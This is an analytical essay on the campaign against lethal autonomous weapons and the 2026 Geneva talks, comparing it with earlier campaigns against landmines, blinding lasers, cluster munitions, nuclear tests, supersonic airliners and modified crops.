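Campaigners against lethal autonomous weapons started early, at the stage when opponents of genetically modified crops had their best chances. In 2013 armies hardly relied on weapons that choose their own targets, so governments could have given them up without losing much. But the campaigners wanted an international treaty, and they sought it in a forum where any member country can block a decision. By the end of 2026 most of the world's governments supported the campaigners, but armies were using weapons similar to those the campaigners had warned about, and governments had still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

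### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons are systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to United Nations guidance cited by Jurist, a legal news service. Once someone switches on such a weapon, it completes every step of an attack, from finding a target to firing. A remotely piloted drone differs because its pilot decides whether to attack.

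Read literally, this definition covers weapons that navies have used for decades. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without waiting for a sailor, who would react too slowly. Few campaigners object to a gun that fires at missiles over open water, but the same definition also covers a drone that searches a town for people to kill.

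Some governments have proposed much narrower definitions. In 2018 China suggested counting a weapon as autonomous only if, among other things, nobody could stop it after launch and it could learn to behave in ways its makers did not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so banning it would change little. American policy has defined autonomous weapons broadly since 2012 but allows them if people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Campaigners instead demand "meaningful human control". Neither phrase specifies how much control is enough, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that people still debate the precise nature of these weapons.

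Human approval can also be a formality. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds approving a target recommended by a computer system called Lavender. The army replied that its analysts examined each target independently. Lavender does not fire weapons, so it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But if the report is right, a rule that only required a person to approve each attack would not have changed much in Gaza.

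### From Parliament Square to the General Assembly

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, launched in London on 23 April 2013, when a friendly-looking humanoid robot crossed Parliament Square handing out stickers. Human Rights Watch, an international research and advocacy group, coordinated the campaign at first. It had published a report on autonomous weapons five months before the launch. Before the report, according to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, critics had often confused autonomous weapons with ordinary drones, and their objections ranged from poor aim to the fear that robots would make wars more likely. The report helped them focus on machines that kill without a human decision.

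Many of the founders had worked on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Their coalition grew to more than 180 organisations, including human rights groups, peace groups, churches and roboticists. But none of its members had a large financial interest in a ban, unlike the farmers who opposed modified wheat.

Scientists were the campaign's most prominent allies. In 2015, more than 3,000 artificial intelligence and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning of a "military AI arms race" (Sauer, 2016, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*). The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, organised the letter, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk also signed it. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies sent a similar warning to the United Nations.

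That November the institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a film about eight minutes long. In it, an executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone with a camera, face recognition and a few grams of explosive. Swarms of the drones then kill politicians and students. The campaign had no real victims to show, so it used a fictional attack. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats in Geneva, and millions of people watched it online. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 policy, objected that the film ignored possible defences and that no government was mass-producing such drones for terrorists to acquire.

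The campaign also won over two respected authorities on the laws of war. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the weapons morally repugnant in 2018. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to limit the rest. In October 2023 they jointly urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

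The UN General Assembly began voting on the subject the same year. The table gives the votes in its First Committee, where all member states first consider disarmament resolutions. The 2026 figures come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold reports on disarmament talks for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | American vote |
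|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Completing the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | Advancing to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

Support hardly changed as the requests became more demanding, which suggests that most governments meant what they had voted for. But the campaign lost the United States, which joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in voting against the 2026 resolution. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the 163 governments in favor could not start negotiations in Geneva by outvoting the opponents.

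Campaigners quote several other counts, which measure different things. About 130 countries have signalled support for a treaty, including some with no seat at the Geneva talks. During the November 2026 conference, the campaign counted 98 governments that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Just over 70 governments had accepted a particular draft as the basis for negotiations.

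Poll results on autonomous weapons depend heavily on the question. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2026, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. In an earlier Ipsos poll in 28 countries, about three in five people opposed using fully autonomous weapons in war. Many people who would not rule out the weapons may still want them regulated.

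### The Convention and its consensus rule

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members adopted the most recent in 2003. A ban on autonomous weapons would become the sixth protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

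The Convention's members decide by consensus. Many other international bodies vote when they cannot agree, at least on procedure, but the Convention's members do not. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has gradually changed from an aspiration into a requirement, which gives great leverage to any government willing to withhold its agreement.

Supporters of a treaty accepted this consensus rule because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the Convention. A protocol that these countries accepted would restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons.

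In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations on, and a year later more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted their final report in September 2026, after American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened several widely supported provisions.

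### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members had to decide on the next step at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

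Russia was already blocking the Convention's other business. The week before, it had refused to approve the agendas of two annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war unless observers spoke only at the end of the day, and both meetings ended without an agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the main target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time as an observer to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty were not working together on everything. When the Review Conference opened, Russia blocked its agenda too.

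The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. Governments on the other side replied that the law's drafters had not had automated targeting in mind. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of discussions about voluntary guidelines. The International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

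A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. The delegates then rewrote the proposal behind closed doors until nobody objected. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" a "protocol", with weaker words such as "consider and formulate" as alternatives |
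| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

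Russia never accepted the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. At about 4.30 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or something voluntary, though any member can still block a binding protocol.

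Most reports blame Russia and the United States together for the failure of the proposed binding mandate. The American government openly opposed the mandate, but Russia was already using its veto on the last night, so it is hard to know whether the United States would have used its own. The proposal might still have failed if Russia had given way. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can let a more stubborn government take the blame for blocking it.

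### Progress or delay

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had told governments to reject any mandate for less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". The campaign lost by that standard, and it called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, called the result an "empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). The Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

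Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the Geneva talks a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, also called it a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

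The new mandate goes a little further than the one from 2023, under which the experts only had to formulate elements of an instrument. They now have to write the instrument itself by a fixed date. But both mandates require consensus and leave the instrument's legal status open, the two points on which opponents of a treaty have insisted. The result is closer to the American proposal for voluntary guidelines than to the seven countries' proposal, although the Americans had wanted five years.

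The seven countries could also have blocked the final text, since the consensus rule gave them the same veto as Russia. Blocking it would have left the Convention with no mandate on autonomous weapons and made it easier to argue for negotiating elsewhere. They chose to continue the talks, so they are partly responsible for another two years in Geneva.

### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

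Campaigners have won bans on three other conventional weapons since the end of the Cold War. Those campaigns are the closest comparisons for the campaign against autonomous weapons.

| Weapon | Military use before the ban | Where governments agreed | Largest military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Almost none | Inside the Convention | Joined |
| Landmines aimed at people (1997) | Very common | Outside the Convention | The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out |
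| Cluster munitions (2008) | Common | Outside the Convention | The same four stayed out |

The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for prohibiting a weapon before armies use it widely. In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could burn a soldier's retina from a distance. The Red Cross gathered doctors and lawyers to describe what this would do to people, and Human Rights Watch campaigned against the weapons. The United States dropped its opposition in 1995, and that October the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol by consensus. It bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently, a cruel weapon that armies had little need for. They could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs.

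Armies valued landmines much more. A minefield is a cheap way to slow an enemy, and American generals considered mines essential to the defence of South Korea. But mines stay in the ground after a war and explode when a farmer or a child steps on them. The Red Cross estimated in the 1990s that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and survivors who had lost legs spoke at its events. In May 1996 the Convention's members agreed only to restrict the use of mines.

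That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. Only governments that supported a ban could take full part in the negotiations, and they could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The Clinton administration asked for an exception for Korea, failed to get it and did not sign. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

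Norway followed the same plan for cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on impact and then act like landmines. Israel dropped up to four million of these small bombs on southern Lebanon in 2006, mostly in the last days of a war, and the bombing became a trigger event. The Convention's members could not agree that November to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo a few months later. In December 2008, 94 governments signed a treaty.

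The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions had some effect even on countries that never joined. The United States, for example, used almost no landmines after 1991, but it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and landmines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. These governments had supported or at least accepted the bans until they thought they might need the weapons.

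### Rosert and Sauer on the landmine model

In 2020 the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines. They concluded that the autonomous weapons campaign was copying the earlier successes too closely and was unlikely to get a treaty through the Convention. Sauer himself belongs to an association of scientists that helped found the campaign.

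Rosert and Sauer's main objection is that autonomy is something a drone, a tank or a ship can do, not a kind of weapon. An inspector can recognise a landmine by looking at it, but the same drone may wait for an operator's order on one flight and attack by itself on the next. According to the summary in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, published by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, governments therefore cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category. Rosert and Sauer would instead require armies to keep meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target.

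In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer also criticise how campaigners frame the harm. Opponents of landmines and cluster munitions argued that these weapons are indiscriminate, because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Campaigners reused this argument against autonomous weapons. But Rosert and Sauer point out that if the main complaint is that machines cannot recognise civilians, the weapons become acceptable once machines can. They recommend arguing that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurately it shoots.

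Image recognition has improved greatly since they wrote, so their warning about the argument that these weapons are indiscriminate looks well founded. The Red Cross now argues much as they advised. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that the ethical problem is "not something that you can fix with better technology". The dignity argument also has a weakness. The victim dies whether the killer is an accurate machine or a careless pilot, and a government that believed machines would spare more civilians could claim a moral duty to use them.

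The cluster munitions treaty offers a good answer to the objection that autonomous weapons are hard to define. Its negotiators also faced a weapon with uncertain borders, and they settled on limits during the negotiations. They exempted munitions that contain fewer than ten small bombs, provided that each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target and can disable itself. Disagreement about a definition is therefore a weak reason to refuse to start negotiating, and it may be an excuse. Sauer calls regulation "difficult, yet imperative and feasible" in the full title of *Stepping back from the brink*.

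The campaign has since taken much of the advice. It now asks for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require human control over the others, where it once demanded only a simple ban. Seventy countries accepted a draft built on similar ideas, but the United States and Russia remained opposed. Better strategy may have won over hesitant governments, but there is little sign that it persuaded the governments with the most to lose.

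### Why governments have not left

According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, campaigners in both earlier cases left the Convention after one failed effort, whereas the campaign against killer robots stayed through two cycles of review conferences. The article attributes the delay partly to the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted meetings, but the pandemic cannot explain why governments were still meeting in Geneva at the end of 2026.

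A better explanation is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve less without the major powers than the landmine treaty did. Most landmine victims live in countries where armies or rebels have laid mines, and those countries can stop laying mines and clear their fields whatever the United States does. Renouncing autonomous weapons does not protect a country's people from another country's drones, and it may put the country's own army at a disadvantage. Poland or Finland, for example, would have to consider what Russia might do with autonomous weapons if they gave up their own.

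Another difference is that no government has led treaty talks outside the Convention, as Canada and Norway did. The seven countries behind the 2027 proposal are the obvious candidates, but they asked for a protocol inside the Convention. The Convention's expert group also made just enough progress each year to make leaving look premature, whereas the 1996 and 2006 conferences gave campaigners clearer failures to point to.

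The pressure to leave is growing. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare a "parallel process" like those of 1997 and 2008. Tegmark wants governments to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Governments could ask the UN General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, much as supporters of the nuclear test ban used the Assembly to bypass India's opposition in 1996. The Assembly also started the negotiations that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

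Repeating this would probably be harder than the earlier treaties suggest. Governments negotiated them in the two decades after the Cold War, when European countries did not expect to fight a major war. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic guide based on the advice of experienced campaigners, refers in its subtitle to "campaigning in challenging times".

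### Victims, military value and current wars

When the campaign against autonomous weapons launched, it had no victims to show, whereas the landmine campaign could explain the problem at once with a photograph of one of the thousands of amputees.

The wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza have since produced many victims of drones, but campaigners can attribute few of these cases to autonomous weapons. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and adds that people still control these weapons, though very remotely. Tegmark says that slaughterbots are already "killing innocent civilians". Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few places but have not spread widely, and Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths from such weapons in Ukraine. NPR's and Tegmark's descriptions could both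 be accurate, depending on how much human involvement a weapon can have and still count as autonomous. Families whose homes are hit by drones usually cannot find out whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

The same wars have made autonomy more valuable to armies. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, but a drone that can recognise a vehicle and steer itself for the last few hundred metres can still hit it after losing contact. One pilot could also manage several such drones at once. These advantages are greatest during a war, when a government is least likely to give up a weapon its enemy keeps.

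Compliance would be hard to check as well. Governments can count landmines and blow them up in front of witnesses, but an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely controlled one only in its software, which a soldier could change after the inspectors left. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute warns that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build these weapons. She offers this as a reason to hurry, but it also suggests that a treaty between governments would leave much of the danger in place.

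Military value explains the four outcomes better than the presence of victims. Blinding lasers had hardly any victims, yet governments banned them by consensus because few wanted the weapons much. Armies did want landmines and cluster munitions, and campaigners won those bans only by leaving the consensus forum and proceeding without the largest military powers. Visible victims seem to have helped persuade the remaining governments to go ahead. Autonomous weapons have few identified victims and high, rising military value, and their opponents have stayed in the consensus forum, where any government that values the weapons can block a ban. Four cases cannot establish a rule, particularly since the most recent success was in 2008, a much calmer period.

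The campaign probably made the most difference at the beginning. In November 2013, seven months after its launch, the Convention's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which were still mostly hypothetical. Without the campaign, governments would probably have started these talks years later, perhaps only after the war in Ukraine had begun. It is much harder to name a weapon that an army gave up, or even delayed, because of the talks.

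### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Campaigners who cannot persuade governments may win commitments from technology companies instead, but companies can withdraw them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. It then shut Anthropic out of defence work by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

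Anthropic's demands differed from those of Stop Killer Robots. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. Rosert and Sauer had warned about this kind of objection because it weakens as the technology improves.

Anthropic was also poorly placed to stop the practice by refusing, because it was one of several suppliers and its customer was the government. McDonald's had been able to keep genetically modified potatoes out of its restaurants because it was the customer. Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said that the contract preserved human responsibility for the use of force.

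Anthropic sued, and the courts have so far reached opposite results on two versions of the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier that sets conditions, and would not stop the armed forces from using autonomous weapons with another supplier's software.

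## What the four campaigns have in common and where they differ

The size of a campaign is a poor guide to its outcome. The campaign against autonomous weapons has more than 180 member organisations and the votes of most of the world's governments, but it has not secured a treaty. Congress ended the American supersonic airliner project four years after two Harvard scientists started a campaign against it with a mailing list.

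The table pairs each campaign that won with one that lost or won much less. Nobody has yet won a ban on autonomous weapons, so the landmine campaign is the winning one in that pair. Each row describes the situation around the time of the main decision, unless it gives other dates.

| Case | Coalition breadth | Framing | Elite allies | Timing | Veto points | Cost of giving way | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
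| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Broad | Fallout in children's milk | Kennedy, who could decide | After hundreds of tests, with talks under way | Against the campaign: Moscow, or a third of the Senate | Low by 1963 | Ban since 1963 |
| Underground nuclear tests | Narrow in the 1960s, very broad by 1982 | Danger of nuclear war | Members of Congress; Gorbachev from 1985 | With large testing programmes in place | Against the campaign: either superpower | High until the Cold War was ending | Almost 30 more years of tests |
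| American airliner | Narrow in 1967, broad by 1970 | Sonic booms, then wasted taxes | Senator Proxmire, who could fight each funding vote | Before the first flight, with regular budget votes | For the campaign: either house could refuse money | Moderate | Cancellation in 1971 |
| Concorde | Fairly narrow | Sonic booms and engine noise | Nobody able to cancel it | After a binding treaty | Against the campaign: either government could insist | High | Passenger service from 1976 to 2003 |
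| Crops in Europe | Broad | Food that shoppers could not avoid | Supermarket heads and five governments, who could decide | As imports began, after mad cow disease | For the campaign: five governments could block a majority | Low for food, high for animal feed | Few modified ingredients; no approvals for over five years |
| Crops in America | Fairly broad | Shoppers' right to know | Few, apart from some large buyers | After farmers had adopted the main crops | Hardly any | High for soybeans, low for potatoes and wheat | Wide planting, but no modified potatoes or wheat |
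| Autonomous weapons | Broad | Machines that kill without a human decision | Scientists, the Red Cross and the UN chief, who could only endorse | Early in 2013, but amid major wars by 2026 | Against the campaign: any of 128 countries | High and rising | No treaty |
| Landmines | Broad | Civilians who had lost legs | Canada's foreign minister, who could convene talks | After decades of use, with a deadline of about a year | None outside the consensus forum | Low for most signatories | Ban since 1997, without the largest military powers |

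### Entries that could be different

Some of these entries depend on the year. Giving up atmospheric tests was a small concession in 1963 because the armed services could continue testing underground, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff had still opposed the idea that April. The row on underground tests covers both a movement that had nearly vanished by 1966 and one that filled Central Park in 1982. The airliner's opponents were a single-issue league for most of their existence, but *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) counts more than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups that lobbied Congress against the aircraft.

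Concorde's entry for allies is also debatable. The Labour government of 1964 wanted to cancel the aircraft, so Concorde's opponents had a more sympathetic government than the American campaigners, whose president was determined to build a supersonic airliner. But the treaty with France deterred the British government from trying to cancel, so the table treats it as lacking the power to decide.

The European governments' veto was weaker than it looks, because the Commission could legally have approved crops without their agreement but chose not to. American crops share one row of the table, although the circumstances of the potato and the wheat were almost the opposite of the soybean's.

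The least certain entry is that countries lost little by giving up landmines. It describes the countries that signed the treaty, and countries that badly needed mines were less likely to sign, so the entry partly reflects the outcome it is supposed to explain. Five countries near Russia have since decided that they lose too much by going without mines.

### Coalition breadth

Broad support was not enough for a campaign to win. The campaign against autonomous weapons includes churches, human rights groups and roboticists, and the nuclear freeze campaign won referendums in nine states, but neither got what it demanded.

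A broad coalition comes closer to being necessary. All four winning campaigns in the table had one by the time they won, and the airliner's opponents lost every vote until they built theirs. But a narrow coalition can win a smaller contest. The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and a few governments were enough to win the ban on blinding lasers.

Harrison gives another example of a small group winning. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned a test flight in northern Sweden for SCoPEx, a geoengineering (deliberate climate alteration) experiment. They hoped to eventually release particles that reflect sunlight. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard cancel the project. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harrison calls this coalition broad, but three of the four members he names are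 environmental organisations.

A broad coalition seems to have helped most when it drew supporters away from the other side. Free-market economists gave conservative senators a reason to vote against the airliner, European supermarkets stopped defending the seed companies, and North American farmers who grew other modified crops opposed modified wheat. The campaign against autonomous weapons has recruited many groups that had no stake in the weapons, but not the armed forces of any major power.

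### Identifiable people or enormous dangers

The size of the claimed danger did not decide the outcomes. The airliner's opponents, who mainly complained about noise, did better than the freeze campaign, which warned of a war that could destroy whole countries.

A campaign's ability to point to particular people who bear the harm is a better guide to its outcome. Opponents of atmospheric tests could point to children who drank milk, opponents of the airliner to residents under its route, and opponents of landmines to farmers who had lost their legs. European shoppers are a weaker example, since nobody showed that modified soya had made them ill, but they could no longer choose what they ate.

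The idea that campaigns win when they can point to such people fits six of the eight outcomes, all but Concorde and American crops. The idea that they win when they warn of deaths on a vast scale fits only three, or four if landmines count as that kind of danger.

This comparison makes identifiable harm look somewhat more important than it was. The two airliners threatened the same sort of people with the same sonic boom, and European and American shoppers were offered the same soybeans, so identifiable harm cannot explain the different results within either pair. Its apparent importance comes entirely from the nuclear and weapons pairs, where what decision-makers stood to lose by giving way also differed. The Semipalatinsk campaign provides further evidence for identifiable harm, because it succeeded against underground tests after leaks had endangered nearby families. Blinding lasers are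 evidence against it, since governments banned them when they had blinded hardly anyone.

Harrison thinks injustice persuades the public better than risk does, and the campaign against the flight in Sweden supports this. The flight would have released no particles, so it could not have altered the climate, but newspapers could describe an Indigenous people opposing a powerful American university backed by Bill Gates. In Europe, activists called the largest seed company "Monsatan". Both campaigns had people with a grievance and somebody to blame, which may matter more than proof of harm.

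### Allies who can decide and allies who can endorse

Every winning campaign had an ally with the power to act on its demand. Kennedy could sign a treaty, Proxmire could oppose the funding each time it came up, the head of the supermarket chain Iceland could take products off his own shelves, and Lloyd Axworthy could invite governments to Ottawa.

Such allies therefore look necessary, but partly by definition, because only somebody with power can change a policy. A more informative question is whether the ally took up the demand before victory was likely. Proxmire voted against the airliner when only 19 other senators did, and Iceland acted a year before its larger rivals. Their support helped cause what followed, or at least came before the campaigns had clearly won.

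A powerful ally is not sufficient. Kennedy had favoured a test ban since 1956, but he resumed atmospheric testing in 1962.

Allies who could only endorse a demand had much less effect. The UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and thousands of researchers have called for limits on autonomous weapons, but none of them can change Russian or American policy. More than a hundred Nobel laureates endorsed Golden Rice, which campaigners opposed, and their support had no more effect.

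Endorsers mattered when they could reach the people who decided. The physicist Richard Garwin apparently won a senator's vote against the airliner in a 90-minute conversation. Harrison describes a larger example from Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991. American and Soviet experts who wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons convinced two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to create a programme that helped remove and destroy the weapons in Kazakhstan. Harrison believes that earlier protests against nuclear testing made the experts' work there easier.

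### Three kinds of timing

Starting before anyone has invested much helps, as the contrast between Boeing's unfinished prototype and Concorde suggests. But an early start is neither necessary nor sufficient. Opponents of landmines won even though armies had used the weapons for decades before the campaign began, and opponents of autonomous weapons started early and have not won. The value of starting early also depends on who is developing the technology. Harrison expects universities to be more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already spent heavily.

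Trigger events don't reliably decide outcomes either. Mad cow disease helped European campaigners, but the StarLink recall did not stop American farmers from planting modified maize. The airliner's opponents won even though the most dramatic events in their campaign were broken windows.

Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power suggests that a trigger event changes policy only if opposition is already organised. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors, which offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, huge protests broke out in Germany, and Merkel faced losing state elections to the Greens, who had campaigned against nuclear power for decades. She reversed the policy, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. France kept its reactors after the same accident,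 and the difference was probably that Germany already had an organised opposition.

A budget or treaty calendar helps a campaign that benefits from delay. The airliner needed new money every year or so, so its opponents could lose several votes and still stop it. If they had a 20 per cent chance of winning each of five independent votes, they would have a 67 per cent chance of winning at least one. Delay also helped European campaigners, because no new crop could go on sale without approval.

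Delay hurts a campaign for a treaty, though, because the weapon stays legal in the meantime. World Politics Review points out that opponents of autonomous weapons have waited through ten years of conferences. The landmine campaign, by contrast, had a date for signing its treaty.

### Vetoes and the cost of giving way

Whenever a friendly official or government in the table held a veto and nobody overrode it, the campaign won. Such a veto is nearly sufficient, although the official still has to want to use it. It wasn't necessary, since the test ban depended on Soviet agreement and two-thirds of the Senate, and the landmine campaign succeeded by moving to a forum where its opponents had no veto. Opponents of autonomous weapons have neither won the agreement they need nor moved to such a forum, and Løvold describes how Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" was enough to prevent treaty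 talks.

How much each campaign's target stood to lose by giving way fits the outcomes best. The campaigns won when the target had little to lose and failed when it had a lot to lose, with the airliner campaign in between.

The best evidence comes from comparing outcomes within a single case, because the campaigners and the public stay the same. European supermarkets gave up genetically modified soya in food but mostly not in animal feed, and American food companies refused the genetically modified potato but kept the modified soybean.

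Germany is an exception if cost means the cost to the whole country. Its government gave up reactors worth billions, and one energy company, Vattenfall, sought €4.7 billion in compensation. But the companies bore most of the immediate loss, while Merkel's party risked losing elections if she kept the reactors open. The outcome probably depends on what the person deciding stands to lose. This would also explain why a supermarket with rivals nearby gave way faster than a government.

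### Harrison's estimates

Harrison's essay is a rare attempt to put numbers on the influence of protests against technologies. He estimated that protest made Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops 30 to 50 percentage points more likely, Reagan's change of policy on nuclear weapons 20 to 40 points more likely, and the treaties that followed 5 to 15 points more likely.

He also covered campaigns outside the table. His highest figure, 40 to 70 points, is for specific British promises to cut emissions in 2019, after the climate group Extinction Rebellion had blocked London streets. He gives 30 to 60 for the Harvard experiment and 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out. He estimates that protest added 5 to 25 points to the first national bans on CFCs, the chemicals in spray cans that damage the ozone layer, and 1 to 10 to the stricter international rules of 1990. For Sweden's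 decision in the 1960s not to build nuclear weapons, he gives 1 to 15.

Harrison spent two to four hours on each case and asked experts what he had missed. He had studied European crops in more depth for another essay. He also disclosed that he had joined several protests against AI. He set the ranges by personal judgement, without a formula, and another careful reader could arrive at quite different ones.

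Harrison also had to correct his measure of influence. At first he subtracted the probability of the outcome without protest from 100 per cent, as if protest had made success certain. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, objected that this exaggerates influence. If a ban had a 30 per cent chance without protest and a 60 per cent chance with it, the original method gives an influence of 70 points, while the true figure is 30. Harrison then changed the definition but did not say whether he had recalculated the numbers.

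Even the corrected figures are easy to misread as the chance that the protests made the difference. Suppose the protests raised the chance of the European halt by 30 to 50 percentage points, to 80 per cent. The chance that they made the difference is then 38 to 63 per cent, assuming they never worked against a halt. The lower end seems more plausible for the halt, because Austria and Denmark were hostile to modified crops before the main campaign. A figure nearer the top is probably right for the supermarkets' decisions.

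Some of the other estimates also need care. The 5 to 15 points for Kazakhstan refer to its surrender of inherited weapons by 1995, and the campaign probably had a larger effect on nuclear testing in 1989. Harrison dates the letter against the Harvard flight to February 2022, which cannot be right, because the committee responded to it by postponing the flight until 2022. The error doesn't affect his argument, but mistakes like this happen when someone reads about a subject for only a few hours.

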